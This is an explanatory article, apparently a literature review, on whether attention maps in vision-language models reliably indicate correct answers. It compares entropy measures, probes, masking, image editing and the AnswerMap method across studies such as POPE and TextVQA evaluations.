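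The results are just as weak for POPE alone, which matters because pooling different kinds of question can hide a relationship that exists within one kind. For all three models, the two measures predicted correct POPE answers with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. PaliGemma may be a partial exception. Mann and colleagues' best prediction from a wider set of attention features explained less than 1% of the variation for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL but 8% for PaliGemma, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28.

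They also trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention maps, including entropy and fragmentation in each layer. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 52% to 55% accuracy, which is close to chance if the test contains equal numbers of both, as the paper implies. Without that balance, the classifier would do worse for LLaVA-1.5 than always predicting "right", which would score 67.6% because the model answered that share of the questions correctly.

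A larger network did better, using as input the attention on every patch in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 (18,432 numbers per question). The table compares it with other ways of predicting whether LLaVA-1.5's POPE answers are correct.

| Signal in LLaVA-1.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of areas | 0.501 |
| Spatial entropy | 0.504 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 |
| Linear probe on the last hidden state | 0.620 |
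| Network trained on the full attention maps | 0.725 |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 |

The full maps therefore contain information about whether the answer is correct that entropy and area counts leave out. The network could use the position of the bright patches and, since its input apparently wasn't rescaled, the total attention on the image. It didn't receive the image or the question, so it couldn't directly check whether the bright patches showed the right object.

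The hidden-state probe's advantage varies between models. The probe reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. The gap between the two hidden-state probes for LLaVA-1.5 is hard to explain. The paper recommends layer 31 for this model, which is the last layer if the count starts at 0, yet it reports only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last hidden state.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two correlations, but it is a companion report rather than a replication. Its nine authors include all seven of the first paper's authors, and both papers use the same 3,090 items and the same code. Some figures differ. For example, the AUROC of PaliGemma's hidden-state probe on the open-ended questions is 0.834 in the first paper and 0.738 in the companion.

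### Hiding the brightest patches

Attention can matter to the answer even if the shape of the map doesn't predict whether the answer is right. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that the models need attention to extract visual features, but that its structure can't be used to judge how reliable those features are.

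The paper reports no control that masks random patches, although a separate test compares important neurons with random ones. In LLaVA-1.5, 30% of the image is about 173 patches, and hiding that many could remove part of an object even if they were chosen at random. The loss from masking random patches would probably be smaller, since the pruning experiments found that models can do without much of the image. But without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 8.2-point loss is due to choosing the brightest patches.

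Even with the control, the test would be about location, because it would measure whether the patches that get the most attention are useful. Both sharp and diffuse maps can rank the right patches highest.

### Sharp maps with wrong answers

Mann and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to two kinds of mismatch. They examined 100 POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. In about 15% of them, attention was concentrated in one small area on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was one.

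The opposite mismatch appeared in about 22% of correct answers, where attention was scattered. Its entropy was above 4.5, which is more diffuse than an even spread over 90 patches. Most of these questions were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, so the evidence was spread over the image too. The source of the 22% figure is unclear, because a sample of failures contains no correct answers and POPE asks about objects, not weather.

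These percentages alone don't show that concentration is uninformative, and the near-zero correlations are stronger evidence that it is. Suppose 15 of 100 wrong answers and 40 of 100 right answers have a sharp map. Then 40 of the 55 answers with a sharp map, or 73%, are right, so a sharp map is a useful sign. To judge this from percentages, we need the share of sharp maps among right answers and the share of scattered maps among wrong ones.

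In another example, PaliGemma wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, even though its attention map had a very low entropy of 0.321. Attention spread evenly over two patches would have an entropy of 0.69, so nearly all of it must have been on one patch. Mann and colleagues describe this as sharp attention on the dog, but one patch may not include the collar. The low entropy could also come from an attention sink, because the formula doesn't exclude sinks.

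Using the number of attention areas to predict whether an answer is right has a similar problem on counting questions. In a photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three areas, as it should, but the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence. A rule that rates answers as more reliable when the map has a single area would rate this answer low for the wrong reason, and would rate a correct "Three" just as low.

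### Counting objects instead of patches

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, argue that entropy over patches can be high because an object is large rather than because the model is uncertain. If attention spreads evenly over the 40 patches of a sofa, the entropy is 3.69. If it is split evenly between one patch of a dog and one of a lamp, the entropy is only 0.69, even though the second map makes it less clear which object the model is describing.

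Their method first uses a segmentation model to label each patch with a class such as "sofa" or "dog". It adds up the attention on each class and calculates the entropy over classes, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. The sofa map now scores 0, and with ten classes the other map scores 0.30. The method then combines this with M, the total attention on the image:

R = M × (1 − class entropy)

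A head that gives the image 20% of its attention and has a class entropy of 0.30 gets a reliability score of 0.14. The final score is an average over heads and middle layers.

Song and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 photographs and used R to separate the real objects it mentioned from the invented ones. The AUROC was 0.766 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.757 for the 13-billion-parameter one. VAR, an existing method that uses attention in the middle layers, reached 0.749 and 0.747. Attention can therefore help detect invented objects, but R includes the total attention on the image, so the result doesn't show how much concentration contributes.

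Class entropy can also be low when attention is on the wrong object. If the model writes "dog" while attending only to the sofa, the class entropy is 0.

They also changed the attention scores while the model wrote, with a stronger change in heads whose attention was spread over many classes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 47.9% to 24.2%. The share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1% to 68.2%, and to 37.8% with a slightly stronger setting, so the model partly avoids errors by naming fewer objects. This isn't a clean test of concentration either, because the method adds a positive amount to the scores of the visual tokens, which tends to raise the total attention on the image.

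### Does it help to attend to the right place?

Mann and colleagues never compare the maps with marked evidence regions, so their study doesn't show that the location of attention is uninformative. The older *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) makes that comparison. It tested earlier question-answering models on GQA images with boxes around the objects needed for each reasoning step.

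Their score measures how far the average attention inside a box exceeds the image average, in standard deviations. If the average weight is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the average inside the box is 0.05, the score is 2. They calculated the correlation between this score and performance for each type of reasoning step. The table shows the results for three of the eight types for UpDown, an earlier-generation model. Object-based attention weights regions that a detector has proposed, while spatial attention weights the cells of a regular grid.

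| Reasoning step | Object-based attention | Spatial attention |
|---|---|---|
| Read an attribute of an object | 0.331 | −0.017 |
| Compare objects | 0.217 | 0.237 |
| Relate objects to each other | 0.058 | −0.170 |

These figures are for soft attention, one of the two ways of computing the weights tested in the study. Where attention falls can predict performance, but this depends on the task and the kind of attention. Even the highest correlation explains only about 11% of the variation. Spatial attention, which is closer to a patch map, was also poor at finding the boxes. Its average score for reading attributes was 0.725, compared with 3.241 for object-based attention.

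Attention and accuracy could be correlated because large, clear objects are easy both to find and to recognise. Changing the attention directly gives better evidence that where a model attends affects its accuracy. Accuracy fell by 7.39 percentage points when Chen and colleagues replaced UpDown's attention with random weights, and rose by 8.00 when they replaced it with weights on the correct regions.

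The model could get some answers right without attending to the right region, either by guessing the usual answer or by looking at another object that happened to suggest the correct one. Attending to the right region also wasn't always enough to get the answer right. In one example the model failed to recognise a policeman, and in another it attended to people with a bag but missed the van that the question also required.

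These results don't transfer directly to current models. UpDown uses a single attention map to select image features, whereas LLaVA-1.5 has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so changing one map would probably matter less. Results from current models are also less encouraging. The ViCrop paper and *Seeing but Not Believing* both found that average attention is higher on the image region containing the evidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. A better test would compare how well the location, concentration and total amount of attention predict correct answers on the same questions.

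### How much attention does the image receive?

The total attention on the image may be more informative when the model has to choose between the image and misleading text. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four models 2,000 questions about photographs, each with a short document that contradicted the photograph. For example, the photograph might show a dog while the document mentions a cat.

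One study measured the last prompt token's attention to the image as a share of its total attention to the image and the text after it. If the image receives 0.06 and the text 0.14, the share is 30%. The study averaged this share over all layers and tested whether a low value predicted that the model would follow the document.

| Model | Answers that followed the document | AUROC of a low image share |
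|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 699 of 2,000 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1,244 of 2,000 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 948 of 2,000 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1,405 of 2,000 | 0.77 |

In all four models, a low share of attention on the image is a moderately good warning sign that the model will follow the document instead. This is a narrower question than whether the answer is right. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion, and differences between questions could contribute to the link. The test mixes questions about objects, colours and spatial relations, which may differ both in how much attention the image receives and in how easily the document misleads the model.

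Some models also prefer one answer regardless of its source. The researchers paired items so that a dog photograph with a cat document was matched by a cat photograph with a dog document. In 28% to 41% of pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, following the document once and the image once. A test with only one version would count some of these answers as reliance on the text.

The share of attention on the image isn't a general measure of reliability, because a misleading document can raise it. InternVL3, Qwen2-VL and, slightly, LLaVA-1.6 attended more to the image when the document was false than when it was correct, but their accuracy was much lower with the false document. A high share may therefore occur when the image and document conflict. Among those conflicting items, a higher share still makes an answer based on the image more likely.

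Total attention to the image also changes during long answers. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) measured it in Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It fell as the text grew. At the end, it was lower for wrong answers than for right ones in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the difference was significant in seven.

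In the two Qwen models, total attention to the image fell, but the share of it on the evidence rose. Attention on the evidence can still fall in such a case. For example, if total attention to the image drops from 0.20 to 0.05 while the evidence's share rises from 10% to 15%, attention on the evidence drops from 0.020 to 0.0075. Longer reasoning could cause some of the decline in image attention even if the image patches' attention scores stay the same, because the weights are spread over more tokens and must still sum to 1.

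Whether low attention to the image is a warning sign also depends on the task. Raghu and Pandev rejected the 5% of otherwise accepted answers with the least image attention during reasoning, then accepted others to keep the total at 90% of the questions. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.94 percentage points on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but raised it by 1.87 points on MathVista, which tests mathematics with diagrams. Once the model has read the numbers from a diagram, it may be able to finish the calculation without attending to the image again.

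## How can one test what a model recognised, and not only where it looked?

To find out what a model recognised, researchers have to change something and see whether its answer changes, or examine the vectors that an attention map leaves out. Several of these tests come from a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a text model's output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

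Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that process a text with a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, and then combine the words' vectors in one attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

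Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the same.

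The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that didn't mix information between words before the attention layer, so mixing is a likely cause of the poor agreement. After mixing, the vector at "waste" also contains information from the words around it, so a high weight there doesn't show that the word itself mattered.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In models that attend to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the highest weight changed the predicted category but removing the random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed it. One reason may be that several sentences each contain enough information to classify the text.

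Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one by one until the model's predicted category changed. In 10 of 16 models, removing weights in order of their gradients took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention for more than half of the texts. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. The model might never produce Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, as they acknowledge. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

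A later retest partly supports the first objection. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that whole models could be trained to make similar predictions with different attention for text classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The 2019 correlations come from models with one attention layer, so they don't carry over to vision-language models, which have hundreds of attention heads. The mixing problem still applies, because vision encoders mix information between patches. It is also still necessary to test whether changing the attention weights changes the answer.

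*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports such a test on V\* questions that models had answered correctly only with extra internal reasoning steps. The researchers removed those steps and redistributed attention across the image during the answer, without changing the total attention on the image. Even the most favourable distribution, which the paper calls oracle attention, recovered only 49% to 60% of the correct answers, so attention affects these answers but doesn't fully account for them.

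### Hiding, editing and cropping

The table compares six tests that go beyond an attention map.

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the region | The answer depends on something in the region | Images and answers |
| Edit its content | The answer depends on that content | Images and answers |
| Ask about the crop alone | The region is sufficient when shown this way | Images and answers |
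| Compute gradients | Small changes there would affect the output | The model's internals |
| Apply the logit lens | A visual token's vector favours the right word | The model's internals |
| Train a probe | The vectors contain the information | Internals and labelled examples |

Hiding a region is informative only when compared with hiding other regions of the same size. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that a trained component attended to most lowered accuracy on V\* from 83.8 to 36.5. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7, so the component evidently finds regions that matter. Without this control, a drop such as the 8.2 to 11.3 points that Mann and colleagues measured is hard to interpret. One random region isn't enough, since it may happen to cover the target. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a paper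 on testing attention heads, recommends drawing the random controls many times.

Hiding a sign removes its letters, its colour and any evidence that a sign is there, so a changed answer doesn't show which of these the model had recognised. Another test is to block attention to the sign's tokens, which *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls attention knockout. This leaves the picture intact, but neighbouring tokens may still contain information about the sign.

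Editing the image is a more specific test. If someone repaints "OPEN" as "SHUT" and the answer changes from "open" to "shut", the model must have located the word, encoded it and used it. If the answer stays the same, any of these steps may have failed. The new lettering should match the original, because larger or clearer letters would be easier to read.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow* also describes causal patching. This method runs the model on an original image and an altered one, then replaces the original's visual-token hidden states at a chosen layer with those from the altered image. If the answer changes, later layers use something that differs between the two images. If patching changes the answer at layer 5 but not at layer 25, the model has probably taken the information it uses from the visual tokens by layer 25. The swap of value vectors between medical scans works in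 a similar way.

Asking the model about the crop alone tests whether that region is enough to answer the question. Because cropping also removes the surroundings and usually enlarges the sign, a correct answer doesn't show that the model could read the sign in the whole photograph.

### What gradients add

Gradients connect a patch to the answer more directly than attention does, but they measure only the effect of small changes. If the shop's name appears twice in the image, changing one copy slightly may not affect the answer, even though the model uses both.

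Gradients are also hard to compare between questions. When a model chooses between two answers, the gradient of its probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A confident answer can therefore have weak gradients everywhere, including on the patch that decided it. Gradients can still rank the patches within one image, because the same factor applies to all of them.

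Gradients did better than attention in Serrano and Smith's text models, but methods that trace an output back through the network don't always do better on images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, with AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards from the output. One test inserts content gradually, highest-ranked first, and gives a higher score to rankings that restore the answer sooner. Rollout scored 0.681 on the MMStar benchmark and 0.622 on VisualPuzzles, against 0.646 and 0.540 for AttnLRP. When the researchers deleted content instead, the two methods scored almost the same on both benchmarks.

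### Reading the content of visual tokens

The logit lens often misses information that a visual token contains, because in its simplest form it checks only the top-ranked word. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, made the test more sensitive by comparing the right word only with its competitors. If the object is red, their method, VELens, calculates

s = share of competing colour words that rank below "red"

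for every visual token at every layer. Suppose "red" ranks 900th in the vocabulary, "blue" 700th, "green" 2,000th, "white" 5,000th and "black" 8,000th. The ordinary logit lens finds nothing, but s is 0.75 because "red" beats three of its four competitors. The program summarises the scores within the object's box for each layer, and a small classifier combines the layers to judge whether the evidence is present.

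Veikherman and colleagues tested this on photographs with labelled colours, materials and shapes. They also trained classifiers on attention from the words that name the object or the candidate attribute. The table shows AUROC for LLaVA-1.6-7B. "Location" refers to distinguishing the inside of the object's box from the outside.

| Signal | Location | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
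| Attention | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| VELens | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Attention is better for finding the object, and the content of the tokens is better for identifying its properties. The attention classifier combines all the layers, so its perfect score for location doesn't show that an ordinary heatmap would locate objects as well.

Veikherman and colleagues then examined the models' wrong answers, using attention to test for location and VELens to test for the attribute. They found both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because a probe can make mistakes, they also added noise to the object to calculate a lower limit on these shares. For LLaVA, the probe did not detect this evidence in 15.6% of the original errors and, as the published limit implies, in about 69% after the noise was added. They assume that the probe would fail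 to detect the evidence at least that often when it really is missing. At most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 23%, of the errors can then lack the evidence, so at least 77% must contain it. The corresponding limit for Qwen is 61.0%.

That assumption may not always hold. If a model encodes the shape of a fire hydrant but not its colour, the probe may still predict "red" from the vectors because hydrants are often red. Noise hides the shape too, so the test with noise could underestimate how often the probe wrongly indicates that the model encoded the colour.

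As with the probes for leg counts, finding the information doesn't show that the model can use it. Veikherman and colleagues therefore increased attention to the object in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which they had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe detects something useful, but about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained. Some of that information may be in a form the language model can't use, or more attention may not be enough to outweigh the wrong answer.

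These results also seem to conflict with the copied-token control, in which giving the model its existing tokens again corrected few errors on small details. But the colour or material of a labelled object is usually easier to preserve than small print, so it makes sense that more errors about colour or material would be failures to use the evidence. A trained probe can also detect traces too weak to help the model when it receives the tokens again.

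### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* (2026), from researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Edge Hill University, uses the model's own answers about parts of the image instead of attention.

1. The program cuts the image into eight horizontal strips and, separately, eight vertical ones.
2. It shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether the thing in the query is present.
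3. It reads the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first answer token and converts them into a probability of "yes".
4. It multiplies the probability for each row by the probability for each column to give a map of 64 cells.

This takes 16 runs of the model. The example below uses three rows and three columns, with one matching truck at the top left and another at the bottom right. The numbers in the headings are the probabilities of "yes".

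| | Left, 0.9 | Middle, 0.1 | Right, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Middle, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Bottom, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The top right and bottom left cells are empty but score higher than the second truck. The paper acknowledges this limitation, which occurs because the program identifies which rows and columns contain a match but not which row goes with which column.

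A second version multiplies the maps from a 3 by 3 grid and a 5 by 5 grid. It also needs 16 runs, and its wider strips give the model more context.

The researchers measured faithfulness, meaning whether a map reflects what the model relies on, in two ways. First, they had the model write an object's coordinates and calculated how often the map ranked the cell at those coordinates above a random one. Second, they took questions the model had answered correctly, painted the eight highest-scoring cells grey and counted how many answers changed. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA and RefCOCOg, which contains descriptions of objects in photographs.

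| Method | Agreement with the model's point (AUROC) | Answers changed by hiding the area | Runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 16 |
| AnswerMap, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 | 0.853 | 52.3% | 16 |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 65 |
| Gradient-based relevance (T-MM) | 0.656 | 36.8% | 1 |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 1 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 1 |
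| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | – |

AnswerMap does best on both tests. Its lead over hiding one cell at a time is small on the second test, and less than one point on three other models, so its main advantage there is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

The results for attention are worse than the earlier evidence would suggest, which the paper attributes to attention sinks. High attention at the edges of the image may be a related cause. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that attention is disproportionately high there in four recent models. Objects that people describe are often nearer the middle, so this would push the score below chance.

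The choice of layer probably contributes too. The researchers call layer 15 the best, but it scores lower than the last layer on agreement. ConFoThinking found that attention in the same model was most often sharpest at layer 22. The comparison also uses plain attention rather than relative or contrastive attention. On Qwen3-VL-8B, plain attention scores 0.634. The comparison therefore shows that AnswerMap is better than an uncorrected attention map, but it doesn't show that attention can't locate the object.

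The paper concludes that attention fails both tests, but on TextVQA, hiding the attended area changed more than twice as many answers as hiding a random area. Attention did fail on GQA, where hiding the attended area changed 3.0% of answers, compared with 4.5% for random areas.

The deletion test can also mislead, because a changed answer doesn't always mean that the original answer came from the hidden area. The model still answered some questions correctly with the whole image hidden. For those questions, hiding only the area AnswerMap chose changed 22.0% of the answers, compared with 2.4% for a random area. The model may guess correctly without the image but be misled by what remains of a partly hidden one.

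AnswerMap also shows more about location than about recognition. When asked for a shop's name, a model may answer "yes" for every strip that contains part of the sign, even if it cannot read the word. Adding a crop of the highlighted area raised accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions from 91.6 to only 92.4, while adding a random crop lowered it to 89.0. The highlighted crop corrected 21 of the 42 wrong answers but made about 17 correct ones wrong.

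The method is more informative when the question is whether an object is present. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, including 223 times when the object was absent. The highest score on the map distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833.

### When no single region is necessary

A region can be useful even though hiding it changes nothing. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input. In one common pattern, the model doesn't need any single attended region for its answer.

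If a shop's name appears both above the door and on the window, hiding only one copy may leave the model's answer unchanged. A test that hides one region at a time would then wrongly suggest that attention was irrelevant.

An average over many images can be misleading when some images contain the same evidence twice. Suppose hiding the brightest region changes the answer in all 40 images with one copy of the name, but in none of the 60 with two. The average of 40% describes neither group. Researchers should therefore report how the results are distributed and also hide the top regions together.

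### A misread shop sign

Suppose the attention map peaks on a sign that reads "BAKERS", but the model answers "BAKERY". *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes errors of this type, in which attention is on the right region but the model's text gives it the wrong attribute. The map alone can't show whether the model misread the last letter or guessed it.

Three tests can help determine what the model recognised. In the first, someone repaints the sign to read "TAILOR" in the same lettering. In the second, the model sees only the sign, in three versions: the pixels it originally received at their original size, those pixels enlarged, and a crop from the original photograph. In the third, a probe trained on other signs is applied to the original visual tokens to see whether it scores "BAKERS" above "BAKERY".

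| Answer after the edit | Crop alone | Probe | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still "BAKERY" | Correct in all three versions | Finds "BAKERS" | The tokens hold the word, but the answer comes from elsewhere |
| "TAILOR" | Correct in all three versions | Finds "BAKERS" | The model uses the sign, but an expectation outweighs the last letter |
| "TAILOR" or a similar word | Correct once enlarged | Finds nothing | The pixels held the detail, but the tokens didn't |
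| A wrong word | Correct only from the original | Finds nothing | Resizing removed the detail |
| A wrong word | Wrong in all three versions | Finds nothing | The model can't read this lettering |

In the first row, the model may be guessing from bread in the window, even though attention peaks on the sign. One can test this by hiding the sign and the bread separately and comparing each result with the effect of hiding several random areas. If only hiding the bread changes the answer, the attention map highlighted the wrong source for that answer.

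Raising attention to the sign's tokens would help test the diagnosis in the second row. If the answer becomes "BAKERS", the tokens already carried the word but had too little influence on the answer. If it doesn't, the diagnosis could still be right, because this kind of intervention left most such errors uncorrected in Veikherman and colleagues' experiment.

The tests can also give conflicting results. If the probe finds "BAKERS" but the model can't read the crop at its original size, the probe may be using traces that the language model can't use. If the probe finds nothing but the model reads the same crop, the probe may be too weak, or the surroundings may have interfered when the encoder processed the whole photograph. One photograph isn't enough to settle this, so the edit is worth repeating with several words, including pairs that differ only in the last letter.

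### Testing a commercial model

Hiding, editing and cropping work on a commercial model because they only require sending images and reading answers. Gradients, the logit lens, probes, attention knockout and causal patching require access to the model's internals, which the company would have to provide.

AnswerMap falls in between, since it needs the probabilities of the first answer token. The researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol through its API, using 16 calls for an 8 by 8 map and 58 for a more detailed one. They show example images but no accuracy figures for this model. If the company doesn't provide probabilities, one can ask about each strip repeatedly and count the answers. This is slower and less precise. For example, 13 "yes" answers out of 20 would give an estimate of 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.11.

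For the shop sign, one could also ask the model separately whether the sign in the crop reads "BAKERS" and whether it reads "BAKERY". If the model answers "yes" to both, its original answer probably didn't depend on a clear reading of the last letter.

An attention map from an open model can suggest which area of an image to test in a commercial model, but it doesn't show where the commercial model attended. The commercial service may resize images before the model receives them, so the tester needs to know the size limit or try several sizes to compare a crop from the original with one from a smaller copy. Even then, the tester can't tell whether the tokens for the original image lacked the detail or the model didn't use it, because that requires access to the tokens.
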